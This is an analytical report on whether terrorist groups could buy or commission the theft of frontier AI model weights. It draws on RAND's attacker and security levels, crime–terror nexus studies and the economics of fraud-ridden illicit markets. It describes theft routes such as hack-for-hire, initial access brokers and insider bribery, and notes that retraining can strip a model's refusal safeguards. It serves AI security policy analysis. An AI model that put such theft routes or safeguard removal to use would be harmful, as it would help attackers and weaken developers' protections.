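# Could terrorists buy stolen frontier AI? Evidence from crime–terror cooperation and hacking for hire

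## What a terrorist group would be trying to buy, and from whom

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without going through its developer. Most analysis of who might steal weights concentrates on governments rather than terrorist groups, because intelligence services have the staff and money for the hardest break-ins. Some terrorist groups want to kill very large numbers of people, and a capable model without restrictions might help them do it, but most terrorist groups are weak at hacking.

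If a terrorist group could buy stolen weights, its own lack of skill would matter much less. Criminals sell break-ins, stolen data and access to company networks, and some terrorist groups already deal with criminals. Researchers call any such link, from a one-off deal to an outright merger, the crime–terror nexus. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Banerjee considers theft by low-capability attackers very unlikely and worries more about states. But that argument concerns attackers who break in themselves, and a group with money might not need to.

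### What weights are, and why a copy matters

To train a model, a developer feeds enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and a program gradually changes the numbers until the network's predictions are good. The final numbers are the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, singled them out because they combine the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are stored as a set of files, which total several terabytes for a leading model.

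A thief avoids nearly all of the cost. RAND names only two things that the holder of a stolen copy still needs. One is the architecture, the layout of the network, which the holder might be able to infer from the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, at an estimated price of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that rate, a text as long as a big novel would cost under a dollar. The estimate is from 2024, and it understates the difficulty for a clandestine group, which would first have to rent or buy machines large enough to hold the model and find somebody able to run them.

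The developer's safeguards mostly stop applying once a copy of the model is elsewhere. Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's own computers, so they have no effect on a copy that runs on someone else's. Refusal training stays with the copy because it changes the weights, but further training can undo it. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Nobody can monitor such copies centrally or recall them.

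The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends the argument to stolen weights and adds that a thief wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a company. The extension seems sound because published and stolen weights are the same kind of file, although retraining a frontier model takes far more hardware than retraining a small one. The same report notes that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones. Since a terrorist group can already download an open-weight model legally and for free, a stolen model is valuable to it only for what it can do that the best open-weight model can't.

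### Use access, source code and weights

Reports of "AI theft" regularly run together three things that would be worth very different amounts to a terrorist group.

Use access means being able to send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Every paying customer has it, and so does a criminal with a customer's password. The developer can still filter the requests, watch for misuse and close the account. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it offered outsiders only use access to its most capable models to keep control of the weights and source code. However, an attacker with use access can collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them. RAND includes such imitation among its 38 ways of attacking weights, but most of the experts it consulted agreed that the feasibility of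 attacks specific to AI was very uncertain.

Source code is the set of programs a company uses to train and run its models. Someone who steals the code without the weights would have to repeat the training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a weight file gives its holder a capability at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A state might reasonably prefer the method, because it also helps with every later model. A terrorist group could do almost nothing with it except sell it.

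Weights are also harder to steal because of their size. An engineer can memorize an architecture and walk out with it, as RAND points out, while terabytes of weights have to cross a network or leave on a device, and defenders can watch for that. Thefts of code and know-how should therefore be much more common than thefts of weights. The theft of source code is a serious breach, but it is weak evidence that the same intruder could have taken the weights.

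### Four routes to a copy

The most direct route is to commission a theft. A hack-for-hire firm carries out the break-in for a paying client, so the client needs money and a target but no technical skill. The thief could also be an employee of the AI company. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired. Either way, the group has to tell the seller what it wants, and a request for the weights of a well-known model would surely make the seller wonder who is asking.

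A group could instead buy a way into the company's network and carry out the theft itself. Initial access brokers are criminals who break into networks and sell the entry to others. Exploit brokers sell software flaws and tools that use them, especially zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Prices for these services vary enormously, but they all leave the hardest part to the buyer, who still has to find the weights inside the network, get past the inner defences and move a very large amount of data out without setting off an alarm. A group that can do this is already good at hacking, so this route helps unskilled groups least.

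A terrorist group would not need a break-in if it bought the weights from someone who had already stolen them for their own reasons. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* includes sale to other states among the possible motives for theft, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. Both discuss what a thief might gain, but neither documents an actual case. A state that had spent years on a theft could have good reasons not to share the weights. The buyer would also need to tell a genuine frontier model from a relabelled open-weight one before paying.

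The last route is to download a publicly leaked model, which requires no seller and no money except to run it. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. The two were a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true because a person who holds a copy legitimately can post it without a break-in.

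### Terrorists, criminals and the US list

A terrorist group is a non-state organisation that uses or threatens violence for political, religious or ideological ends. An organised crime group is a lasting organisation that commits serious crimes for profit. Both kinds of group may kill, smuggle or extort, so it is easier to tell them apart by their aims than by their actions.

The main official list of terrorist groups in the United States used to follow roughly this line. According to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, the State Department applies three tests when it designates foreign terrorist organisations. A group must be foreign, it must engage in terrorism or have both the ability and the intent to, and it must threaten US nationals or US national security, which includes economic concerns. On 20 February 2025 the department added eight cartels and gangs, including the Sinaloa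 Cartel and MS-13 (Rubio, 2025, *Terrorist Designations Of International Cartels*). By 13 November 2026 the list included 22 Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups, according to *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB. By comparison, the department designated 18 groups of any kind in the decade before Donald Trump's second term, according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

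This changes what a count of crime–terror links includes. On the day of the latest addition, the US Treasury also sanctioned two Guatemalan trafficking organisations, Los Huistas and Los Mendoza. The official statements, reproduced in *November 13, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), describe their work receiving, storing and moving drugs for Mexican cartels as material support to terrorists. A researcher who defines terrorism by the current US list would have to record these shipments as cooperation between criminals and terrorists, although in 2024 they would have counted only as drug trafficking. Totals from before and after February 2025 are therefore not comparable unless the cartels are excluded.

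The older meaning of "terrorist" is more useful for the question of stolen weights. Cartels have plenty of money and criminal contacts, and they have killed a great many people, but they depend on customers and territory, and a terrorist designation is not evidence that they want mass casualties. They should be classed with organised crime, as possible sellers or middlemen.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

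The usual way to judge who could steal model weights is to use two scales that RAND published in 2024. The first sorts attacks into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. The second has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. The researchers developed both scales in consultation with experts, after interviewing 32 people from government, the security industry, AI companies and related fields. The staffing and budget figures in the first scale are upper bounds for a single operation.

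| Attacker level | People and time | Budget | What they start with | RAND's examples | Matching defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals, capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 can likely stop most |
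| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with access and far fewer resources | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 can likely stop them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely stop most |
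| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5 could plausibly stop most |

The defences become more intrusive at higher security levels. At SL2, a company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, the company runs a programme against insider threats, and authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave it.

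RAND's table lists terrorists as an example of OC3, but the level is defined by people, time and money, and that definition takes precedence over the examples. A terrorist organisation reaches OC3 only if it can put something like ten experienced professionals to work for months with serious infrastructure behind them. The listing therefore doesn't mean that RAND found terrorists to be as good at hacking as the big criminal syndicates. OC3 is also the most mixed level. RAND put insiders and outside hackers together because defending against either takes a similar investment, not because they have similar abilities.

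A single scale also has the drawback of merging money, skill and access into one number. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an alternative, the STIX vocabulary for sharing information about cyber threats. It has separate fields for the attacker's sophistication and type, with "terrorist" as one of twelve types. This is useful for describing a group that hires hackers, because the type then describes the group and the sophistication describes the hackers.

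RAND's definitions allow for this because they describe operations, regardless of who pays for them. A group of amateurs that hires a first-rate criminal crew is running an OC3 operation. Hiring probably can't get it much beyond that level. The richest terrorist groups may be able to afford the $10 million budget at OC4, but that level also includes legal cover and the interception of communications, which criminals can't sell without a government's backing. So the important threshold against a commissioned theft is SL3. Some developers have committed to stopping syndicates and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and others have made no public security commitment.

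Even SL3 is defined only as a level at which a company can "likely" thwart an attack, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. A group's own OC level hardly matters if it buys from an earlier thief or downloads a leak, since a copy stolen by an OC5 operation could end up with people who could not have carried out an OC1 operation.

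## Theory: when criminals and terrorists deal with each other, and when illicit sales fail

A terrorist group that wants to buy stolen weights, or to commission a theft, must find a criminal willing to deal with it and then make sure it gets what it pays for. Research on the crime–terror nexus is mainly about whether the two sides want to deal at all. Economists have a simple model of whether a sale between strangers can work, and cybercrime researchers have applied it to stolen goods sold online.

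### The crime–terror continuum

The usual starting point is the crime–terror continuum, which Tamara Makarenko proposed in 2004. It is a line with organised crime at one end and terrorism at the other, and groups move along it as their surroundings change. Makarenko (2005) places four relationships on the line: alliances, operational motivations, convergence and the black hole.

In an alliance, the groups stay separate but trade with or help each other, once or over years. In the early 1980s, the Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing terrorist group, reportedly worked with the Naples Camorra on a kidnapping and several assassinations (Mullins and Wither, *Terrorism and Organized Crime*, 2016). A terrorist group would buy a technical service at this stage, and what it can buy depends on whom it already knows. For example, a group that gets its guns from smugglers would need those smugglers to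 know a hacker before it could hire one.

Makarenko uses the term "operational motivations" for the stage at which criminal and terrorist groups adopt each other's methods. For example, terrorists run their own frauds, and drug traffickers plant bombs. A terrorist group at this stage would train or recruit its own hackers, so an investigator should expect to find members, not hired outsiders, doing the hacking.

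Convergence means that one organisation pursues both politics and profit. Such a group would be the best-placed buyer because it has a criminal income and long-standing criminal contacts. But a group that cares more about profit has less reason to want mass casualties, and it might well prefer to sell a stolen model. The black hole is a weak or failed state in which such groups operate freely. Operating there protects a group's members from arrest but does little to help them buy weights, because the hackers and the computers that can run a large model will mostly be elsewhere.

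The continuum is a set of categories and doesn't show how often groups reach each stage. Omelicheva and Markowitz (2021) explain in *Rethinking Intersections of Crime and Terrorism* that Makarenko later redrew it as two planes, one for borrowing methods and one for merging. The change makes sense because a group can learn credit card fraud without a criminal ally. Mullins and Wither judge that terrorists use criminal methods themselves at least as often as they deal with criminals, and that the dealings are mostly short-term. However, their judgment concerns crimes like fraud, robbery and kidnapping, which a group can learn by doing. Breaking into a well-defended company is much harder to learn, so a group that wants model weights has a stronger reason than usual to look for outside help.

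### Why they deal, and why they often don't

Phillips and Schiele (2023), in *Dogs and Cats Living Together?*, explain cooperation as a trade-off between efficiency and security. A criminal partner can supply specialised knowledge, forged documents, smuggling routes or money, but any partner can betray the group. They argue that a terrorist group under heavy police pressure has more reason to accept this risk. If it tried to learn money laundering itself, its mistakes would attract ordinary police as well as counterterrorism services. It does better to hire professionals, as the Basque group ETA did when it got arms and false documents from the Camorra. Criminals earn money from such deals, and terrorism may also draw the police away from them.

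This account explains what terrorists want more convincingly than what criminals will agree to. A careful criminal would avoid selling to a group under close surveillance. *Actual and Potential Links Between Terrorism and Criminality* (2006), by Pat O'Malley and Steven Hutchinson for the Canadian Centre for Intelligence and Security Studies, treats alliances as unusual for this reason among others. Established crime groups live off their home state's economy and don't want a revolution there. The Medellín cartel refused to keep up contacts with two Colombian guerrilla groups in the 1980s. Terrorists also have reasons to avoid criminals. People who work for money may take money to change sides, and a group that claims to fight for a cause loses support when the public sees it with gangsters. Mullins and Wither note that the Provisional IRA went to great lengths to hide and deny its criminal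 income.

O'Malley and Hutchinson allow for three exceptions: weak states, illicit markets that existing syndicates control, and newer transnational crime groups that profit from disorder. In most of their examples from weak states, the terrorists supplied armed protection or safe passage, as when Colombia's FARC and Peru's Shining Path guarded drug production. A hacker has no use for either, so a terrorist group can offer little except money, which many less dangerous clients can also offer.

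Omelicheva and Markowitz argue that research on criminals and terrorists exaggerates cooperation and neglects competition and coercion. Al-Qaeda's North African branch may have sold protection to South American cocaine traffickers or simply extorted money from them, and an outside observer would see the same payments either way. Researchers also count contacts between individual members as partnerships between organisations. That criticism matters less for stolen weights, because a purchase needs only one willing thief, so a terrorist with a relative at a company that holds the weights could be more dangerous than a formal alliance with a cartel.

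The size of the group also matters. Small cells need very little money for an ordinary attack. O'Malley and Hutchinson give low estimates of $5,000 for the 2000 bombing of the USS Cole and $10,000 for the Madrid train bombings. Such cells do not need a steady criminal income or the contacts that come with it. The likely buyer of an expensive technical service is a large, lasting organisation.

### The market for lemons

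Suppose a terrorist group has money but no criminal partner who can help, so it turns to strangers on the internet. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) gives the standard model of the problem it faces, using the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down again.

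Suppose a stolen item is worth $1,000,000 to the buyer if it is genuine and nothing if it is fake. Genuine sellers want at least $400,000 for their trouble and risk. If one listing in five is genuine and the buyer can't tell which, a purchase is worth $200,000 on average. A sensible buyer won't pay more than that and genuine sellers won't accept it, so no sale happens, even though an honest deal would leave the two sides $600,000 better off in total. A sale is possible only if the share of genuine listings is at least the seller's minimum divided by the item's value, which here is 40%.

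The market can fail even when nobody sells outright fakes. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) restates Akerlof's example. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a seller accepts any price above the item's quality, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5 times its quality but can't judge it before buying. At a price of 0.8, only items of quality 0.8 or less are offered. Their average quality is 0.4, so a buyer will pay at most 0.6. Buyers likewise offer less than the asking price at every other price, so nothing sells. Stolen AI models also vary in quality, since an old or small model is worth much less than the newest one.

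Herley and Florêncio apply the model to the chat channels where criminals of the 2000s sold stolen card numbers, passwords and hacking tools. Cheats, known as rippers, were widespread. In one study they cite, 22% of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a basic arithmetic check that every real number passes. A seller with a bad reputation could start again under a new name.

They also give an example that happens to have the same share of genuine goods as the one above. A card number sells for $3.50, a genuine one brings in $35, and buyers insist on doubling their money. These figures are consistent only if 80% of the numbers on sale are worthless. Of every 1,000 sales, the honest sellers get $700 and the rippers $2,800. Card numbers still sell because a genuine one is worth ten times its price. The million-dollar item is worth only two and a half times what its seller wants, and with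 one genuine listing in five, it would have to be worth five times that to sell. So a market full of fraud can still supply cheap goods with a large payoff, but expensive goods with a modest margin disappear from it.

The 80% follows from round numbers that the two researchers chose, and none of the studies they drew on recorded a completed sale. Later criminal markets also have better defences against fraud than those chat channels did.

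### Samples, escrow and repeat dealing

A sample helps if it exposes enough of the fakes. Suppose 20 of 100 listings for the million-dollar item are genuine. If testing samples exposes 60 of the 80 fakes, half of the remaining listings are genuine, the expected value rises to $500,000, and a sale can go ahead. The test has to catch at least 50 fakes to make any difference. Terrorist groups can ask for samples too, but samples work best for goods that come in bulk. A seller with 1,000 card numbers can give away ten, but someone with a single valuable item can often offer only pictures or descriptions. Herley and Florêncio point out that a screenshot of a bank balance proves little.

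Under escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer has checked the goods. If the third party is honest, the buyer pays only for a genuine item, and any price between $400,000 and $1,000,000 works. A dishonest third party may keep the money. At a price of $400,000, honest escrow gives the buyer a one in five chance of gaining $600,000, or $120,000 on average, while dishonest escrow costs it $400,000. The buyer should go ahead only if it thinks the third party is at least 77% likely to be honest. Escrow services on criminal markets depend on their reputation with regular customers. A terrorist group is a poor client because it brings extra police attention and can't easily complain in public about a theft.

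Repeat dealing works because a cheat loses future business. Suppose that supplying a genuine item costs the seller $400,000 and the price is $500,000. Cheating brings in $500,000 once and honesty $100,000 per deal, so the seller has to expect at least five deals before honesty earns as much as cheating. A group that wants one copy of one model would buy only once. Herley and Florêncio expect criminals to split into two tiers because of the risk of being cheated. Gangs whose members know each other avoid cheats and make most of the profit, while newcomers trade with strangers and lose money. To join the upper tier, a newcomer has to be useful to its members. Some terrorist groups have dealt with drug traffickers for decades, but this gives them a reputation in the drug trade, not among hackers.

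Unlike ordinary customers, terrorists can enforce a deal with violence. This works only against a seller they can find, so the anonymity that makes online markets attractive also removes terrorists' main advantage.

Online adverts for contract killers are a fair test of what happens when these repairs are missing. The service is expensive and illegal, most customers need it only once, and they can't inspect it in advance. *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020) studied 24 such sites, 20 of them on the dark web. The sellers claimed ties to the military or the mafia to look genuine, and asked for higher prices than earlier studies had found people paying offline. The NZ Herald reports that experts and police who have studied such sites consider them scams, and that nobody has linked a murder to any of them. Several customers went to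 prison, including an Illinois nurse who paid $12,000 in bitcoin and got 12 years. Hacking for hire may work better, because hackers can work for strangers remotely and can often prove that they have done the job.

### What is different about weights

A stolen model is in some ways much easier to check than other dangerous contraband. A buyer of supposed nuclear material needs instruments and expertise to tell whether it is real, while a buyer of model weights can load them and ask the model questions. If the buyer could do this before paying, the lemons problem would nearly disappear.

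A seller who hands over the whole file for a test has given the product away, a problem economists call Arrow's information paradox. Handing over a small part wouldn't help, because a model missing most of its weights doesn't work. The seller could instead let the buyer query the model remotely, but correct answers wouldn't prove that the seller has the file, because a seller with only use access could pass the questions on. Escrow would work better in principle, with a third party running the file to confirm that it works, but that party would need serious computing power and could keep a copy.

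A weak group may also lack the knowledge to judge the answers. The most likely fake is an open-weight model under a false name, which would answer most questions well. It would differ from the real model mainly on hard technical problems, where the group would be least able to tell a right answer from a confident-sounding wrong one. The file itself could also be dangerous. Herley and Florêncio mention criminal software with a hidden function that reported back to its author, and a buyer of a stolen model would have to worry that a thief or the police had added something similar. Overall, buyers should be able to detect fraud more easily with weights than with most contraband, but more easily after paying than before.

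Copying changes the economics of a sale more than checking does. A thief can sell the same file many times at no extra cost, and can't convincingly promise to stop. This is a serious problem for anyone buying a stolen bank login, because several buyers then compete to empty one account. A state that hopes for an advantage over its rivals would also pay much less for a model that others may soon have. But a terrorist group that wants to use the model loses little if others have it too, except that wider circulation makes the developer and the authorities more likely to find out and prepare.

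This makes a sale to terrorists more plausible than the first version of the example implied. A thief who wants $400,000 in total and finds four buyers needs only $100,000 from each. That is below the $200,000 a buyer would pay when one listing in five is genuine, so the sale can go ahead without samples or escrow. The calculation assumes that each extra sale adds no risk for the thief, but every buyer is another person who could talk to the police.

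Anyone who buys a stolen model can resell it or post it online. Once a model is public, its price falls to roughly nothing. A thief who expects a leak will want to sell quickly, starting with the customers who will pay the most to get the model early. Terrorists would probably be among the later customers, if the thief was willing to sell to them at all. A thief with a government client might refuse, because the government would want the model kept secret and could punish a leak.

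### The hired hacker

A further problem with commissioning a theft is that the client can't watch the work it pays for. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about what is going on and may have other aims. *Terrorist Organizations' Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies* (Shapiro, 2007) shows that terrorist leaders have this problem even with their own people. It quotes a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, complains to a cell in Yemen about its accounts. The cell had received $22,301 and spent 45% of it on salaries. It had given no dates for its spending and had made loans without his permission.

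Shapiro argues that the people who handle a terrorist group's money tend to be less committed than its fighters, because the safer job attracts people who would refuse a more dangerous one. In his data on the global jihadist movement, about 40% of captured local operational leaders received a death sentence or life in prison, compared with 8% of support staff. A purchase of model weights would go through support staff, who have the best opportunities to take a share of the money. Shapiro and Siegel (2007) add in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* that leaders stop paying for attacks altogether when middlemen are greedy enough and money is short enough.

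Leaders can audit their agents, pay them by results, punish them, or build ties that discourage betrayal. Shapiro finds that each of these methods makes the group less secure. Audits and payment by results require messages and records, a punished agent may go to the police, and closer ties mean that one arrest exposes more people. He was writing about members and associates. These problems should be worse with a hired hacker, who has no commitment to the cause.

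The client could pay only if a working model arrives, but the hackers would then bear the whole risk of failure. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for an operation at the level of a criminal syndicate. If an attempt costs $1 million and, for illustration, succeeds one time in ten, the hackers would need a fee of at least $10 million to break even on average. If the client instead pays the $1 million in advance, the hackers can keep it, do nothing and report that the defences were too strong. The client could not tell that they were lying, because honest attempts would usually fail too.

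Hackers who succeed in stealing the model hold the file before the client does, so they can keep a copy, sell it to a richer buyer or demand more money. They can also inform on the client. A hacker already in trouble with the police might have little to offer them that is more valuable than information about a terrorist group trying to buy a frontier model, and the heavier penalties for helping terrorists increase the temptation to inform. A group can reduce this risk by hiding its identity, but then it can't threaten the hacker with revenge.

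### Predictions

If this reasoning is right, the record should look something like this:

- Terrorists should buy mostly what criminals already sell to everyone, such as weapons, false documents and smuggling. Custom technical work should be rare.
- When a terrorist group does gain hacking skills, they should come more often from a recruit or sympathiser than from a paid contractor.
- Attempts to buy rare and very expensive items from strangers should usually end in fraud or a police sting. A single well-documented case in which terrorists paid strangers for a difficult break-in and got what they wanted would be strong evidence against this.
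- Hacking services should be most reliable for small, standard jobs that the customer can check, and least reliable for large one-off jobs.
- Offers of stolen AI models and code should include many fakes, and genuine material should soon become cheap or free.
- A terrorist group should be more likely to get weights after many other people have them than as the first customer of a thief.

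## Statistical and field studies of cooperation between terrorists and criminals

Most research on the crime–terror nexus covers drugs, weapons, smuggling and money, and hardly any covers hacking. It includes one large dataset on lasting cooperation between terrorist groups and organised crime, and several European studies of individual jihadists' criminal records. Cooperation looks rare in the dataset, but in the European studies criminals and terrorists are often the same people. These findings are compatible because the dataset counts organisations and the European studies count individuals.

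### A count of 395 terrorist organisations

The main statistical study, by Phillips and Schiele, tests their theory that terrorist groups trade some security for efficiency when they work with criminals. They started with an existing dataset of 395 terrorist organisations from around the world, which covers 1998 to 2005 and records each group's age, size, ideology and allies. They then searched books, journals, government reports and newspapers for evidence that each group had cooperated with organised crime in those years. They found such evidence for 50 groups, about 12%, and coded the rest as not cooperating.

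The researchers define cooperation as sustained work across organisational boundaries that benefits both sides. They deliberately excluded one-off incidents, and they didn't count shared ideology or statements of support. A group that bought a single shipment of rifles, or bought a stolen model once, should therefore get a 0. So the share of terrorist groups that have ever bought something from a criminal is probably higher than 12%, perhaps much higher. A group also gets a 0 if the researchers found no evidence of cooperation, and small, obscure groups leave little evidence.

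### Which groups cooperate

Phillips and Schiele used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of cooperation while the others stay the same. They had complete data for 386 groups, 48 of which cooperated. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. The table converts each estimate from their main model, which has twelve characteristics, into the chance of cooperating for a group that would otherwise have a 5% chance.

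| Difference from an otherwise similar group | Odds of cooperating multiplied by | A 5% chance becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Involved in the drug trade | 100 | 84% |
| Has a state sponsor | 3.2 | 14% |
| Ten years older | 2.1 | 10% |
| Home country twice as rich per head | 1.8 | 9% |
| Has killed ten times as many people | 1.7 | 8% |
| Has one more terrorist ally | 1.4 | 7% |
| Has an ethnic motivation | 0.3 | 2% |

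The results for drugs, age, deaths and allies held up in every version of the model that included them, but those for sponsorship, national wealth and ethnic motivation did not. There was some sign of less cooperation in democratic countries. Religious ideology made no clear difference, and neither did control of territory in the main model. The territory result is odd because groups that hold territory are the ones that can grow drug crops and tax smugglers.

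Groups in the drug trade were much more likely to cooperate with organised crime: 27 of the 34 did so (79%), compared with 21 of the other 352 groups (6%). These counts can be calculated from the coefficients of a version of the model that has drug involvement as its only characteristic. The difference is not very surprising, since a group that sells drugs needs suppliers, smugglers and dealers, and most of those are criminals. The size of the effect is very uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier of 100 runs from about 26 to 380.

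The other estimates are shaky too. The data include only 48 cooperating groups for twelve estimates, or four groups per estimate, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. The data also don't show which came first, so a group might be deadlier because criminals sold it weapons, rather than cooperating with criminals because it was deadlier. Old, deadly, well-connected groups also get far more attention from journalists and academics. Phillips and Schiele could only find cooperation that somebody had written about, so publicity alone might explain part of the pattern.

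Even if the pattern is real, the reason for it isn't obvious. According to the theory, groups in danger turn to criminals because they need help. But Phillips and Schiele give nearly the opposite reason as part of their explanation for why older groups are more likely to work with criminals, which is that these groups have secured their survival and can take the risk. Their other explanation, that older groups have members who know criminals and a reputation that criminals can check, is more convincing. If that is right, a new group with a lot of money and a wish to kill on a huge scale would struggle to buy anything hard to get, because it has had no time to make contacts.

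### The surprise about state sponsors

Many researchers believe that terrorist groups turned to crime when governments stopped paying them after the Cold War. Phillips and Schiele therefore expected groups with a state sponsor to cooperate less with criminals. Such groups would have less need for money from crime, and their sponsors might want to keep them under control.

They found the reverse. Working back from the coefficients again gives 13 of 31 sponsored groups cooperating with organised crime (42%), compared with 35 of 355 groups without a sponsor (10%). The main model's estimate is compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds of cooperation to a ninefold increase. The estimated increase nearly disappears when they leave drug involvement out of the model, so the result is only suggestive. They tentatively suggest that a group's own crimes can replace a sponsor's money,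 whereas alliances with criminals form for other reasons.

The result matters for weights because a sponsor can supply things that criminals can't, like legal cover and a safe place to work. The British National Crime Agency's yearly review, *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026), rates it highly likely that some foreign states, including Iran and Russia, have sought help from criminals. It adds that services supporting ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) operate from both countries. A government that shelters hackers and also funds a terrorist group could introduce them to each other. That is speculation, and a government would have good reasons not to let a group it funds have a frontier model. But the possibility is a reason not to treat state help and criminal help as alternatives.

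### Europe: the same people, not allied organisations

European researchers mostly start from individuals. Kupatadze and Argomaniz, in *Introduction to Special Issue*, bring together several studies of how many jihadists had a criminal past:

- In 47 cases of jihadist violence in Western countries between January 2012 and June 2016, half of the attackers did.
- In 51 successful attacks in Europe and North America between June 2014 and June 2017, at least 57% of the attackers did.
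- Of 778 Germans who went abroad to fight, about two thirds had a criminal record.
- Of 140 Dutch foreign fighters, 47% had convictions.
- Of the foreign fighters in a Spanish study, about a third had a criminal past.

Europol, the EU's police agency, had also received reports by July 2016 of 816 people involved in both terrorism and serious or organised crime.

These percentages lack a comparison group. More than 70% of the people who left Sweden to join ISIS came from deprived, high-crime areas, and many of their neighbours who had no contact with terrorist groups presumably also had criminal records. Kupatadze and Argomaniz themselves warn that a criminal past is neither necessary nor sufficient for becoming a violent extremist, and that terrorists don't always recruit through existing links with criminals.

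The crimes were also mostly minor. In France they were mainly drug dealing, with some violence and a few armed robberies. A study of 100 jihadist leaders from Africa and the Middle East found that people with a criminal record seldom reached the top, and that most of the leaders' convictions were for jihadist activity. So the people with criminal contacts are usually not the ones who would decide to spend a large sum on a stolen AI model.

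Kupatadze and Argomaniz explain the overlap using the criminologist Marcus Felson's idea of an "offender convergence setting", a place where potential accomplices get to know each other, often without meaning to. It could be a prison, a gym or a neighbourhood like Molenbeek in Brussels. In such places people can exchange skills and services, crime can fund terrorism, and criminals can pick up an ideology. All three happened in the network behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Smugglers provided the explosives, the cell paid for them with drugs, and some of its members had become radicalised in prison.

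In the Madrid case, terrorists bought from criminals, with terrible results, without an alliance between two organisations. Kupatadze and Argomaniz suggest that people who have known each other for years may trust each other, and that a deal between a few individuals is easier to hide. Such trust can replace the escrow and reputation that strangers rely on. However, contacts in a poor district of Brussels or Madrid are much more likely to lead to guns, forged papers or even explosives than to somebody who can break into a well-defended AI company.

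### How much of the nexus is real?

Markowitz reports that critics regard the links between criminals and terrorists as "vastly exaggerated and poorly understood". Part of their complaint is about definitions. Omelicheva and Markowitz point out that most of the standard examples come from countries with civil wars, such as Afghanistan, Colombia and Iraq, where the "terrorists" are often insurgent armies that control roads, fields and towns. When such an army takes money from traffickers, it may be acting more like a local government collecting taxes than a business partner. Omelicheva and Markowitz suggest reserving the term "terrorist group" for transnational organisations, and they expect organised crime to deal mainly with local insurgents.

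They also argue that corrupt officials matter more than most studies admit. Central Asia is a good test because huge amounts of opium pass through it. *Webs of Corruption*, by Omelicheva and Markowitz, argues that the region nevertheless has little terrorist violence, that crime and terrorism overlap less there than people think, and that the state largely determines where they do overlap. Russia's North Caucasus had both militants and criminals, yet no durable nexus formed there between 2008 and 2016. *When Does the Crime-Terror Nexus Fail to Materialize* (Markowitz, 2020) attributes this to the number and instability of the armed groups, some of which were deeply involved in Russia's political and security institutions, making it too difficult and burdensome to work together.

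This criticism also applies to the Essex dataset. One of its examples of cooperation is al-Qaeda's North African branch, which guarded routes across the Sahel for crime groups but may really have been extorting money from them. A researcher who codes newspaper reports as 0 or 1 can't easily tell cooperation from extortion.

Phillips and Schiele accept that cooperation between terrorists and criminals is unusual, but they still found 50 groups that cooperated over eight years, even after excluding one-off deals. Some cases also don't look like taxation or extortion. In the 1990s, for example, Colombian cartels hired the left-wing guerrillas of the ELN to carry out several car bombings. Kupatadze and Argomaniz agree that formal alliances explain little in Europe, and they look for connections between individuals instead.

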